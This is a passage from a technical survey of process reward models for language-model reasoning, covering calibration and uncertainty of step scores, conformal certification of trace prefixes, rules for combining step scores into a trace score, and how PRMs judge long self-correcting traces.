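These figures do not show that the new method beats Park and colleagues' method, which reduced ECE to 0.07 for the same PRM and model. The newer study's quantile regression is a single linear layer on the hidden states, with no fine-tuning inside the PRM. The uncalibrated ECE also differs between the studies (0.77 against 0.51), so they must have evaluated the scores somewhat differently. The newer study's MATH500 results include questions used for training, so they are probably better than they would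 be on new questions.

Calibration also depends on the information in the PRM's hidden states. With ReasonEval's scores for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, the new method worsened the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot recover meaningful uncertainty from a PRM with unreliable signals.

### Doubt about the trace and doubt about the score

A calibrated score of 0.5 can arise in two ways. The PRM may have learned from many similar prefixes that the model succeeds half the time, or the prefix may be unlike anything in its training data, so that 0.5 is little more than a guess. Statisticians call uncertainty about the outcome itself aleatoric, and uncertainty from the predictor's limited knowledge epistemic. More training data can reduce only the epistemic part.

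Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM called BetaPRM to output a separate number for each. The mean μ is the predicted success probability, and the concentration κ expresses how much to trust it. Together they define a beta distribution over the success probability, with standard deviation

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

For μ = 0.5, σ is 0.29 when κ is 2 and 0.05 when κ is 99.

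The training data give the number of successes in 16 rollouts from each prefix, and the loss is the negative log-probability of that number. With μ = 0.5 and a very large κ, the PRM in effect predicts a success probability of exactly 0.5, so 8 successes have a probability of 19.6% and 4 successes have a probability of 2.8%. With κ = 2, every number from 0 to 16 has a probability of 5.9%. The large κ therefore gives a lower loss if 8 rollouts succeed but a higher loss if only 4 do, and it reduces the average loss only where μ is usually close to the true success probability. Unlike quantile regression on measured rates, this loss accounts for the randomness of a small number of rollouts, so that randomness need not widen the predicted distribution.

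Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images. When it picked one of 16 candidate answers, with a penalty for uncertain steps, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the base model. It detected wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM.

They also compared the learned σ with √(μ(1 − μ)), which requires only an ordinary score. In a system that used uncertainty to decide where to sample more, the learned σ gave higher accuracy on all four benchmarks with both base models. On MathVision with InternVL2.5-8B, accuracy was 26.0% with the learned σ and 22.4% with the calculated one. The calculated version also used a different, standard PRM, so κ may not account for the whole improvement. κ is also a prediction learned from training data, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar prefixes, where a warning would be most useful.

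### Disagreement among PRMs

Another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several PRMs and measure how much their scores differ. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but only the second set shows disagreement. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ActPRM, reduces the compute needed by training many classification heads on one shared language model. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each one close to its starting point so that they do not become identical.

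ActPRM has a judge model, QwQ-32B, label a trace if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average score is too close to 0.5 or the heads disagree. With labels for half of the 100,000 traces, it reached an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench, the same as with labels for all of them. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the average score and the disagreement contain different information.

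The best threshold for disagreement was a standard deviation of only 0.005, so the heads usually gave almost the same score. This is unsurprising because they all receive the same hidden state. If the shared model represents step 3 of the jacket trace as sound, every head is likely to accept it. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), which studied reward models for whole responses, reports that disagreement within an ensemble correlated only weakly with error, and that using it to choose training data brought no significant improvement.

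### Disagreement among critiques

A generative PRM can give different verdicts across several critiques of the same step. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) turn this variation into a measure called chain-of-thought entropy. They sample ten critiques, average the verdict probabilities, and compute the entropy of the average.

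In the earlier example, where six of ten critiques accept step 3 and four reject it, the average probability is 0.60 and its entropy is 0.67. The average entropy of the ten verdicts is 0.11, because each is nearly certain. The difference, 0.56, measures disagreement between critiques, and Ye and colleagues interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. If all ten critiques had given a probability of 0.60, the entropy of the average would also be 0.67, but none of it would come from disagreement.

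They tested the measure with Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct as an untrained judge of 1,152 steps from PRM800K. Its entropy predicted whether a verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.521 for random scores and 0.408 for an entropy based on the wording of the critiques. The signal is modest, and the judge was weak. Its verdicts were right on 77.4% of steps, whereas accepting every step would have been right on 88.9%. Discarding the most uncertain verdicts still improved F1 on the rest.

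The disagreement part of the entropy identified wrong verdicts almost as well as the total did. Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the detected errors come from the judge's lack of knowledge, not from noise in the labels. But each verdict is nearly certain once its critique is written, so almost all of the entropy will count as disagreement whatever its cause, as 83% of it does in the example above.

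### Guarantees without calibrated scores

Good calibration on average does not limit how often decisions based on a score go wrong, as *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) points out. Conformal methods set such a limit by choosing a threshold from labelled examples, and the score need not be a probability. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) apply this to step scores. Their method, CROP, keeps the steps of a trace up to the first one that fails the threshold and sends the rest for review or repair. It uses the most permissive threshold for which

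(1 + calibration traces whose kept part contains an error) ÷ (calibration traces + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled traces and α = 0.05, CROP's threshold may leave an error in the kept part of at most four traces. If a new trace also has an error in the part kept at that threshold, it is one of at most five such traces among 100. The new trace is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance of this is at most 5%.

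A poor score doesn't break this guarantee, but it makes the kept parts shorter, possibly empty. In the earlier scores for the jacket trace, step 2 had 0.90 and the wrong step 3 had 0.92, so CROP could not keep step 2 without step 3. Cheung and colleagues found that CROP sometimes kept less of each trace when it used a score with a higher AUROC over steps. One low score on a correct early step is enough to make CROP drop everything after it, although it barely affects the AUROC.

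Stopping at the first failure also helps because later steps can pass even when they build on a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a person with 90 cards loses 8 and buys 14, but the model left out the loss and counted 104. The score flagged that step but not the last four, which carried the wrong total through to the answer. CROP kept the two steps before the mistake, and a second attempt from there reached the right answer. On GSM8K at α = 0.05, CROP kept 81.6% of steps on average, compared with 77.9% for a rule that accepts or rejects whole traces, although the confidence intervals overlap.

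The 5% is an average over traces. If half of the questions are easy and never lead to a failure, the failure rate on the hard half can be 10%. The guarantee also covers only the errors the annotators marked, not those they missed.

Above all, the new trace must be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning it could equally well have been one of them. CROP requires this only of whole traces, so steps within a trace can depend on one another. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) labels an agent's individual steps as successes or failures with bounded error rates, but exchangeability is much less plausible for consecutive steps.

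Park and colleagues also show how to add a conformal guarantee to their lower bound. They calculate how far each predicted bound exceeds the measured success rate on held-out prefixes, then subtract a margin large enough to cover most of the excesses. Their experiments used the 10% output without this correction, so the success probability may fall below it more than 10% of the time. A margin calculated on MATH problems would not guarantee the bound on AIME, where the uncalibrated scores were furthest off.

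## Combining step scores into one score for the trace

To pick the best of several traces, a system needs a single number for each one. Five simple rules are in common use:

- The product multiplies all the step scores.
- The minimum is the lowest step score.
- The mean is the average step score.
- The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores.
- The last score is the score of the final step.

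DeepConf's bottom-10% and tail measures apply the ideas behind the minimum and the last score to windows of tokens.

Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of the jacket trace scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78. The product is 0.50, the minimum and the last score are both 0.78, the mean is 0.88 and the geometric mean is 0.87. What the step scores estimate determines which of these is a sensible confidence for the trace.

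### Deriving the rule from the score

Take first a score that estimates the probability that a step is right, given that all earlier steps are right. The chain rule of probability then says

P(all right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, if step 1 is) × P(step 3 right, if steps 1 and 2 are) × …

If each step's score is the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct, even when errors depend on one another. A PRM trained on labels that stop at the first error learns these conditional scores, because its training data contains no steps after an error. Lightman and colleagues define a trace's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as a product. The result is still an approximation, because a PRM that processes text from left to right scores each step without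 the later ones and so misses any evidence they contain about that step.

If each score is instead the chance that a step is right whatever happened before it, the product is correct only if errors are independent. Without that assumption, the scores only give bounds on the chance that the whole trace is right. For the jacket trace, that chance is at least 0.38, which is 1 minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities, and at most 0.78, the minimum score. The minimum is therefore the most optimistic estimate consistent with the scores, and it is exact only if every trace with an error has one at its lowest-scoring step.

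A step's score may also estimate whether all the steps so far, including that one, are free of errors. The last step's score then covers the whole trace, so it can be used as the trace's score. Multiplying it by the earlier scores would count the same possible errors more than once.

The last score is also the right choice for success probabilities. Suppose a model solves a question about half the time, and the success probabilities along one of its sound traces are 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. The last score is 1.00 because the trace is finished and its answer is right. The product is only 0.23 because it includes early uncertainty that later steps resolved. The minimum is the first score, 0.50, which mainly reflects how hard the question is for the model. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team likewise argue that neither the product nor the minimum suits scores trained on rollouts.

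If each score is the chance that a step is right, the mean is the expected share of right steps, again without assuming that the steps are independent. An expected share of 88% may fairly describe the jacket trace, but one wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong.

The next table compares the jacket trace with two invented ones. One is sound, and each of its 20 steps scores 0.95. The other is faulty, like the jacket trace, and has 19 steps that score 0.98 and one, somewhere in the middle, that scores 0.10.

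| Rule | Jacket trace (faulty) | 20-step trace (sound) | 20-step trace (one bad step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Minimum | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Last | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The product ranks the jacket trace first, and the last score ranks the trace with the bad step first. The mean ranks the sound trace first, but only by a small margin, because the bad step is averaged with 19 good ones. The minimum separates the three traces most clearly here, but it would also give a low score to a trace with an error that is later corrected.

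### Why the product favours short traces

If the scores of 0.95 were accurate, the sound trace's low product would be justified, because twenty steps that each have a 5% chance of error have a 64% chance of containing at least one error. But a PRM may give 0.95 to routine steps that are almost never wrong, and multiplying twenty scores compounds these small underestimates. The product would be 0.82 with scores of 0.99, and 0.98 with scores of 0.999.

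How a trace is cut into steps matters for the same reason. If a step with a 95% chance of being right is split in two, accurate scores for the halves still multiply to 0.95. But if the PRM gives each half 0.95, the product falls to 0.90 even though the reasoning is unchanged.

Overestimates compound as well. If 20 steps each have a true probability of 0.95 but score 0.97, the product is 0.54 instead of 0.36. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares this effect with that of dependence between steps, which usually has the opposite effect. When errors cluster, multiplying the steps' separate probabilities gives too low a result. On short chains of questions, overconfidence mattered more and the product was too high. On long simulated household tasks, dependence also had a substantial effect. The product can therefore be too high or too low, and both errors can grow with the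 number of steps.

Removing a step can also improve a trace's score. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) calculates the effect when the other scores stay the same. Deleting a step with score s raises the logarithm of the product by −log s, whether or not the argument needs that step. In the jacket trace, deleting step 3, which contains the error, raises the product from 0.50 to 0.59. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it. Step 3 did, so deleting it raises the geometric mean slightly, from 0.872 to 0.878. The minimum stays at 0.78. In practice, the PRM would rescore the shortened trace and might lower the scores of steps that no longer follow.

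The geometric mean is the usual correction for length. It belongs to a family that Zheng writes as

trace score = (sum of log step scores) ÷ (number of steps)^α

This ranks traces as the product does when α = 0 and as the geometric mean does when α = 1. Values in between partly correct for length. In the table above, the sound trace ranks above the jacket trace when α is greater than about 0.29. The correction also reduces the effect of a single bad step in a long trace. The trace with one step at 0.10 has a geometric mean of 0.87, about the same as the jacket trace's.

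Zheng tested how much the choice of rule matters. Seven scoring models scored 32 traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview for each question from GSM8K and MATH500. He took one trace, deleted a step, replaced another candidate with the shortened copy, and checked whether the selected trace changed. The selection changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference ranged from 0.7 points for the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM to 26.7 points for a small reward model adapted to score steps.

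This instability did not measurably reduce accuracy. With the Qwen PRM and unedited traces, both rules picked a right answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K questions. On MATH500, the product was right on 372 of 500 questions and the geometric mean on 369, although they picked different traces for 216 questions. Lightman and colleagues also found little difference between rules. Their PRM's accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and they noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

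### Does the best rule depend on the labels?

If the derivations above are a good guide, the last score should work best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on step correctness. Two papers are consistent with this. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last score beat the minimum and the product for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the last score did poorly with human labels and much better with rollout labels.

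Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on PRMs they had trained on different labels. Each PRM picked one of eight answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over seven benchmarks. A majority vote reached 66.2%.

| Labels | Samples | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard | 860,000 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, hard | 3 million | 65.5 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
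| Rollouts, soft | 3 million | 64.4 | 63.7 | 65.5 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |

The last score was the best rule for all four PRMs with rollout labels. Hard and soft labels give the same result because the trace is complete after the last step, so every rollout from there has the same answer. The evidence that the product and the minimum are better for the other two label sources is weaker, because the minimum leads by less than one point and the product only ties with the last score for the judge's labels.

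The pattern is less clear in the same team's results for 11 PRMs, nine of which were trained on other data or by other groups. I would expect

 the two RLHFlow PRMs, which also learned from rollouts, to do best with the last score, but the product was the best rule for both. Counting the best rule for each PRM gives the following totals, with answers from a 7-billion-parameter and a 72-billion-parameter model. One tie counts for both rules.

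| Answers by | Product best | Minimum best | Last best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 9 | 2 | 1 |

One benchmark strongly affects these totals. With answers from the larger model, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B averaged 69.4% with the product and 66.6% with the last score. On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, the product reached 83.4% and the last score 67.1%, but on the other six benchmarks the product led by an average of only 0.5 points. The last step of a multiple-choice solution may do little more than name an option, which would give the PRM less to judge.

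Whether a PRM seems useful can also depend on the rule. With answers from the smaller model, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6% using the product of the step scores and 66.1% using the last score, compared with 66.2% for the majority vote.

Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 favour different rules, mostly by small margins:

- *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared the product, minimum, mean and maximum. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, and the maximum did badly, since one good step cannot make up for an error elsewhere. The paper still uses the minimum by default, on the principle that one error invalidates a proof.
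- *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found the last score marginally better than the product. For one Llama model the averages were 24.7% and 23.7%, and for another they were equal.
- *Grounding the Score* (2026), on problems with images, compared the geometric mean with four alternatives, including the share of steps with a positive score and a score that rewards unbroken runs of right steps. The geometric mean was best or close to best throughout.

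No single rule works best for every PRM. The source of the labels is a reasonable first guide, but comparing the rules on held-out traces written by the same model and scored by the same PRM is a better one. In practice, people often use neither. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for PRMs with other real-valued scores, so it uses the product for Math-Shepherd even though that PRM's labels come from rollouts. It also uses the product for SCAN's PRM, while *SCAN* uses the minimum in its main experiments. *SCAN* found that using the minimum to weight votes for each answer worked better than using it to pick one trace.

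### When the lowest score is on the answer

Using the last score turns a PRM into something close to an outcome verifier, a model that predicts whether the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that this departs from the purpose of a PRM. They also found that the product and the minimum can have the same problem. Both depend heavily on the lowest step score, and if the step that states the answer has that score, the PRM is in effect choosing traces by their answers.

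Zhang and colleagues measured how often the final step gets the lowest score in a solution, using eight candidate solutions per question. The share of such solutions ranged from 9.1% to 54.6% across the 11 PRMs. It was above 40% for four of them (both EurusPRM models, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B) and about 18% for the Qwen team's own two PRMs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high shares to developers optimising PRMs to pick right answers, which rewards judging the answer well whether or not the PRM can find errors in the steps.

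The measure has two weaknesses. Some solutions would have their lowest score on the final step by chance, about one in ten if solutions had ten steps and every position were equally likely. Scores can also fall gradually as doubt accumulates. In the jacket trace, the lowest score is on the answer at step 5, but the largest drop is at step 3, where the error is, so a PRM with those scores has responded to the error.

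A low share doesn't show that a PRM checks the reasoning well, either. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B had the lowest share, 9.1%, but on ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, it found the error only 11.4% of the time. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM had a share of 17.5% and found the error 53.9% of the time. Testing a PRM on such solutions shows more directly whether it judges steps or answers.

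In reinforcement learning, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use the minimum step score as the return, partly because the product of the step scores approaches zero in long traces and cannot handle negative scores.

### Learned combinations

One can also fit the rule to traces whose answers are known to be right or wrong, instead of choosing it in advance. The simplest version would fit only the exponent α in the length correction. A much more flexible version, the NeuralConf network of Liu and colleagues, takes the whole sequence of token confidences as input.

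*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) summarises an agent's confidence values as features for a predictor. Nineteen of these features describe how confidence changes along the trace, such as its average change from one step to the next, and others describe the first and last steps. *GRUET* (2026) gives some reason to include both ends, since the uncertainty of successful and failed attempts at software repair tasks differed most in the first tenth and the last quarter. An agent's first actions may commit it to an approach. In the DeepConf experiments, however, the first tenth of a mathematics trace was a poor guide, so weights fitted to one kind of trace may not suit the other.

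A learned combination also depends on its training labels. If they record only whether the final answer was right, the combination is an outcome verifier that takes step scores as input. It may then learn to give most of the weight to the last step, for the same reason that the last score works well with rollout labels.

### The Recurrent Confidence Chain

The Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), which Gani and colleagues used as one of their measures of internal confidence, carries doubt forward from step to step. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, designed it for cases in which a model writes later steps confidently after an uncertain start. For each step, RCC first computes a local confidence q. It compares the tokens of the step with those of the previous one, keeps only the pairs that are strongly related, and averages the probabilities of the current step's tokens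 over these links. It then updates a running confidence p:

p(i) = δ × q(i) + (1 − δ) × p(i − 1), starting from p(1) = q(1)

The trace score is the final value of p. The setting δ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the current step counts. With δ = 0.4 and the jacket scores in place of q, the successive values of p are 0.98, 0.98, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.84. The trace score, 0.84, lies between the last step's score and the mean.

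RCC is a weighted average in which a step's weight is multiplied by 1 − δ for each later step, so low confidence early in a long trace has little effect on the final score. With δ = 0.4, a step ten places before the end has a weight of only 0.0024, and even a confidence of zero there would barely change the trace score. An earlier method, *Temporalizing Confidence* (2025), included a stricter rule that lets later confidence exceed the lowest earlier value by only a small margin. This rule keeps the score close to the minimum instead of letting the last few steps largely determine it, as RCC does.

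Mao and Venkat tested RCC with two open models on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. The table compares RCC's ECE with the ECE of the average token probability and the best other method in each case.

| Model and questions | RCC | Average token probability | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 3.6% | 14.0% | 10.1% |
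| Qwen3-8B, CLadder | 5.1% | 12.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, mathematics | 5.1% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemma3-12B, CLadder | 11.0% | 11.3% | 10.1% |

RCC had the lowest calibration error in three of the four cases, with a clear advantage on mathematics. The recurrent update may not be the reason, because the other methods start from different confidence values. A fair test would combine RCC's own local confidences using a plain mean, the minimum or the last value. Mao and Venkat also tried several values of δ and found that 0.2 to 0.6 usually worked best, but they do not describe separate data for choosing it, which may make RCC look better than it is. They do not report an AUROC, so it is unknown how well RCC separates right traces from wrong ones. They also did not test the update on PRM scores.

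## Long traces that backtrack and correct themselves

Taking the minimum or product of the step scores assumes that one wrong step invalidates the whole trace, and so does labelling everything after the first error as wrong. The labelling suited the models of its time. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that models which wrote short solutions did not go back over their work, so a mistake usually made the later steps wrong too.

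Newer work still uses the rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* justifies it on the ground that later steps inherit the error, which leaves their own correctness ill-defined. The reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) is meant to drop at the first error and stay low for the rest of the trace. But reasoning models try an approach, doubt it and start again. Suppose the jacket trace continues after step 4, and a PRM that judges single steps well gives these scores:

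| Step | First-error label | Step correctness | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 25% of 80 is 20. | Right | Right | 0.98 |
| 2. The price is 60. | Right | Right | 0.97 |
| 3. 20% of 80 is 16. | Wrong | Wrong | 0.15 |
| 4. 60 minus 16 is 44. | Wrong | Wrong | 0.20 |
| 5. Wait, the second discount applies to 60. | Wrong | Right | 0.95 |
| 6. 20% of 60 is 12. | Wrong | Right | 0.97 |
| 7. 60 minus 12 is 48. | Wrong | Right | 0.98 |
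| 8. The answer is 48. | Wrong | Right | 0.98 |

The minimum score is 0.15 and the last is 0.98, so the minimum rule rejects the trace and the last-score rule accepts it. A PRM that had learned first-error labels perfectly would score steps 3 to 8 at zero, so even the last-score rule would reject a correct answer. If the training labels stopped at the first error instead, the PRM would have no examples of steps like 5 to 8, and its scores for them would be unreliable.

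The first-error label correctly describes the prefix, since the text up to step 8 contains an error. But a reader can't tell from the label whether the answer depends on that error.

### Kept, withdrawn, supposed or repeated

In the original jacket trace, the model keeps the wrong step. Step 3, the steps that use its result, and the trace as a whole should all score low.

Step 3 is still false after the model withdraws it, so it should still score low, but the withdrawal affects how later steps are labeled. Yang and colleagues label these steps by two rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is right. The step correctness labels in the table follow these rules.

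The trace score should then leave out what the model has withdrawn. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write traces that make this easy. Each step is an ordinary solution step, a signal that the previous step is wrong, or a corrected step that replaces it. In the jacket trace, the minimum over the steps that have not been withdrawn is 0.95. However, this method requires working out exactly what a correction withdraws. If step 7 had been "44 minus 12 is 32", the model would still be using a figure that depends on the withdrawn step.

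A model may also explore the wrong reading as a hypothesis: "Suppose both cuts apply to the original price. Then the jacket costs 44. But the second cut comes off the reduced price, so that can't be right." The model asserts nothing false here, so these steps should score high if they follow from the supposition. A low score is appropriate only if the model later treats 44 as the actual price. A PRM that doesn't account for the word "suppose" will wrongly give valid steps low scores.

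Finally, a model may repeat a wrong step while checking it. Yang and colleagues reproduce a trace about a chord AB that subtends an arc of 120 degrees, with a point C on that arc. The model gives angle ACB as 60 degrees, writes "Wait, no", returns to 60, backtracks again and confirms 60. The angle is 120 degrees, because it intercepts the other 240 degrees of the circle. Each confirmation repeats the error and should score low, but a step that repeats the claim in order to reject it should score high. The trace score should count a repeated error only once, whereas a product of step scores penalises every repetition. The trace score should also give no credit for the number of checks.

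Models can also withdraw a step that was right. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a judge to label the steps of traces with correct answers as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion or error. A reversion is a step that needlessly abandons correct reasoning. Because a doubted step may be right, the grading prompt in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) requires the judge to check that step independently before scoring the doubt.

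### How often a second look changes anything

The largest human-labelled evidence on long traces comes from DeltaBench, a benchmark that He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* It contains 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens in 16 sections. For each section, annotators with graduate degrees recorded whether it changed strategy, helped towards the answer, contained an error or reflected on earlier work.

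About 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer, and 27% of the sections were redundant. The share of useless reflections is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers' screening favoured traces likely to contain errors.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer on five mathematics benchmarks. That text mostly confirmed the candidate and rarely changed it. The study counts everything before the first candidate as forward reasoning, so it doesn't show how often models correct themselves in the middle of a derivation.

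*TRACES* had models state their current best answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the right answer first appeared after about a third of the steps, on average. Before that point the models more often restated the problem and recalled definitions, and after it they more often verified and concluded. The test counts a lucky early guess as reaching the answer, so the models may have settled on it later. Even so, a large part of a long trace may consist of checks, in which case an average over all its steps mostly measures the checks rather than the derivation.

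### PRMs and critics on long traces

Yang and colleagues tested whether PRMs misjudge solutions that contain self-correction. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no wrong steps and one with wrong steps that the model later corrected. The table shows the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct.

| PRM | No errors | Errors, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
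| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Some of these rejections may be consistent with the training labels, since a PRM that has learned to flag any error in the solution so far should reject the second set.

The researchers then had a language model label steps by the propagation and cessation rules, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o. The next table shows how the PRMs classified the steps of 800 long solutions. Precision is the share of passed steps that are right, and recall is the share of right steps that pass. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, unlike the F1 of ProcessBench.

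| PRM | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 | 0.768 |
| Fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 | 0.758 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.936 | 0.351 | 0.512 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.828 |

The second row implies that at most 62% of the steps were correct, so marking every step correct would give an F1 of up to 0.76. The Qwen PRM hardly improves on that. If 60% of the steps were correct, the Qwen PRM passed about 84% of the wrong steps, and the new PRM passed about 21%. Part of the new PRM's advantage comes from the test labels, which follow the same two rules as its training data.

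It is less clear that the labels after the first error caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues trained another PRM on the same kind of traces without those labels, adding traces until both PRMs had the same number of labels. When each PRM picked one of 64 answers, both were right on 79.2% of MATH500. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the PRM with the later labels was right on 23.3% and the other on 16.7%, a difference of two problems. Keeping the later labels does provide more training data from each trace, but much of the benefit over older PRMs may come from training on long traces.

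Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, treat the thinking text and the polished response that follows it separately. Their training score for a thinking step combines three parts:

- its similarity in meaning to the corresponding step of the final response
- a judge model's view of its logic
- its similarity to the step before, relative to steps from unrelated traces

Another score measures how well the strategy of the whole trace works. A language model summarises the strategy as a template, another model makes several attempts to solve the problem by following it, and the score is the share of attempts that are correct.

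This PRM takes the final response as input when it scores the thinking, so it can use hindsight that a left-to-right PRM lacks. However, the similarity component may be unreliable for withdrawn steps, because a wrong calculation can closely resemble the correct one in the final response. In that case, the low score has to come from the judge component. If the final response is wrong, the similarity component rewards the thinking that led to it.

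Zou and colleagues tested PRMs by using them to choose 1,000 training examples from 59,000 traces. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection and measured its accuracy:

| Training examples chosen by | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the thinking | 33.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the response | 36.7% | 77.8% |
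| People | 33.3% | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0% | 84.8% |

The older PRM did slightly better when it scored only the response, which fits the idea that it suits tidy solutions, but the difference was one problem on AIME and four on MATH500. The stronger results for ReasonFlux-PRM show that it selects useful training data, but they don't show that it recognises wrong steps.

DeltaBench tests how well critic models and process reward models (PRMs) find errors in long reasoning traces, and the results were poor. The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of 40.8 for finding wrong sections, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview reached 28.4 and 27.0. Critics did worse as traces grew longer, while PRMs were steadier but generally weaker. These critics date from 2024 and early 2025, and critics of finished solutions have since become much better.

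He and colleagues flagged any section that a PRM scored more than one standard deviation below that PRM's average over the whole dataset. They also checked how often the lowest-scoring section of a trace was wrong.

| PRM | F1 with threshold | Lowest section is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4 | 41.1% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 12.0 | 12.6% |
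| Skywork, 7B | 2.2 | 31.6% |

The Skywork PRM looks useless by the first measure and moderately informative by the second, possibly because of the threshold. If a PRM's scores averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.35, the threshold would be below zero and the PRM could never flag anything. Comparing sections within a trace avoids this problem, but it always picks out a section, even when the trace is sound.

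*ReasoningLens* (2026) takes a more controlled approach with its benchmark, LensBench. GPT-5.4 filtered out long traces that already contained errors, marked the exploration structure of the rest, and rewrote selected passages to introduce errors of chosen types. This gives a balanced set of errors at known positions. But the experiments on self-correction showed that models handle inserted errors differently from their own, so success on LensBench may not carry over to natural mistakes.

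### Where to cut

The choice of step boundaries matters more in long traces. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) split traces at blank lines and found that 82.2% of the paragraphs contained a single kind of mental process, such as a derivation or a check. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3.

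If each unit has a 2% chance of a false alarm, as in the earlier example, a flawless trace has a 90% chance of at least one flag at 112 units and a 97% chance at 182. The chance is 28% for a flawless trace with 16 sections, the DeltaBench average. He et al. obtained those sections by splitting traces at blank lines and having GPT-4 group the pieces into subtasks.

Larger units also have a drawback, which is that one unit can contain both an error and its correction. Yang and colleagues taught a model to mark its own steps, and on MATH500 these averaged about 400 tokens, long enough for this to happen. Suppose the success probability in the jacket trace is 0.70 after step 2, 0.10 after step 3 and 0.95 after step 5. If steps 3 to 5 form one unit, the scores show a rise of 0.25 and no sign of the error. This does no harm when the scores are used to choose an answer, but it makes them unreliable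 for locating mistakes.

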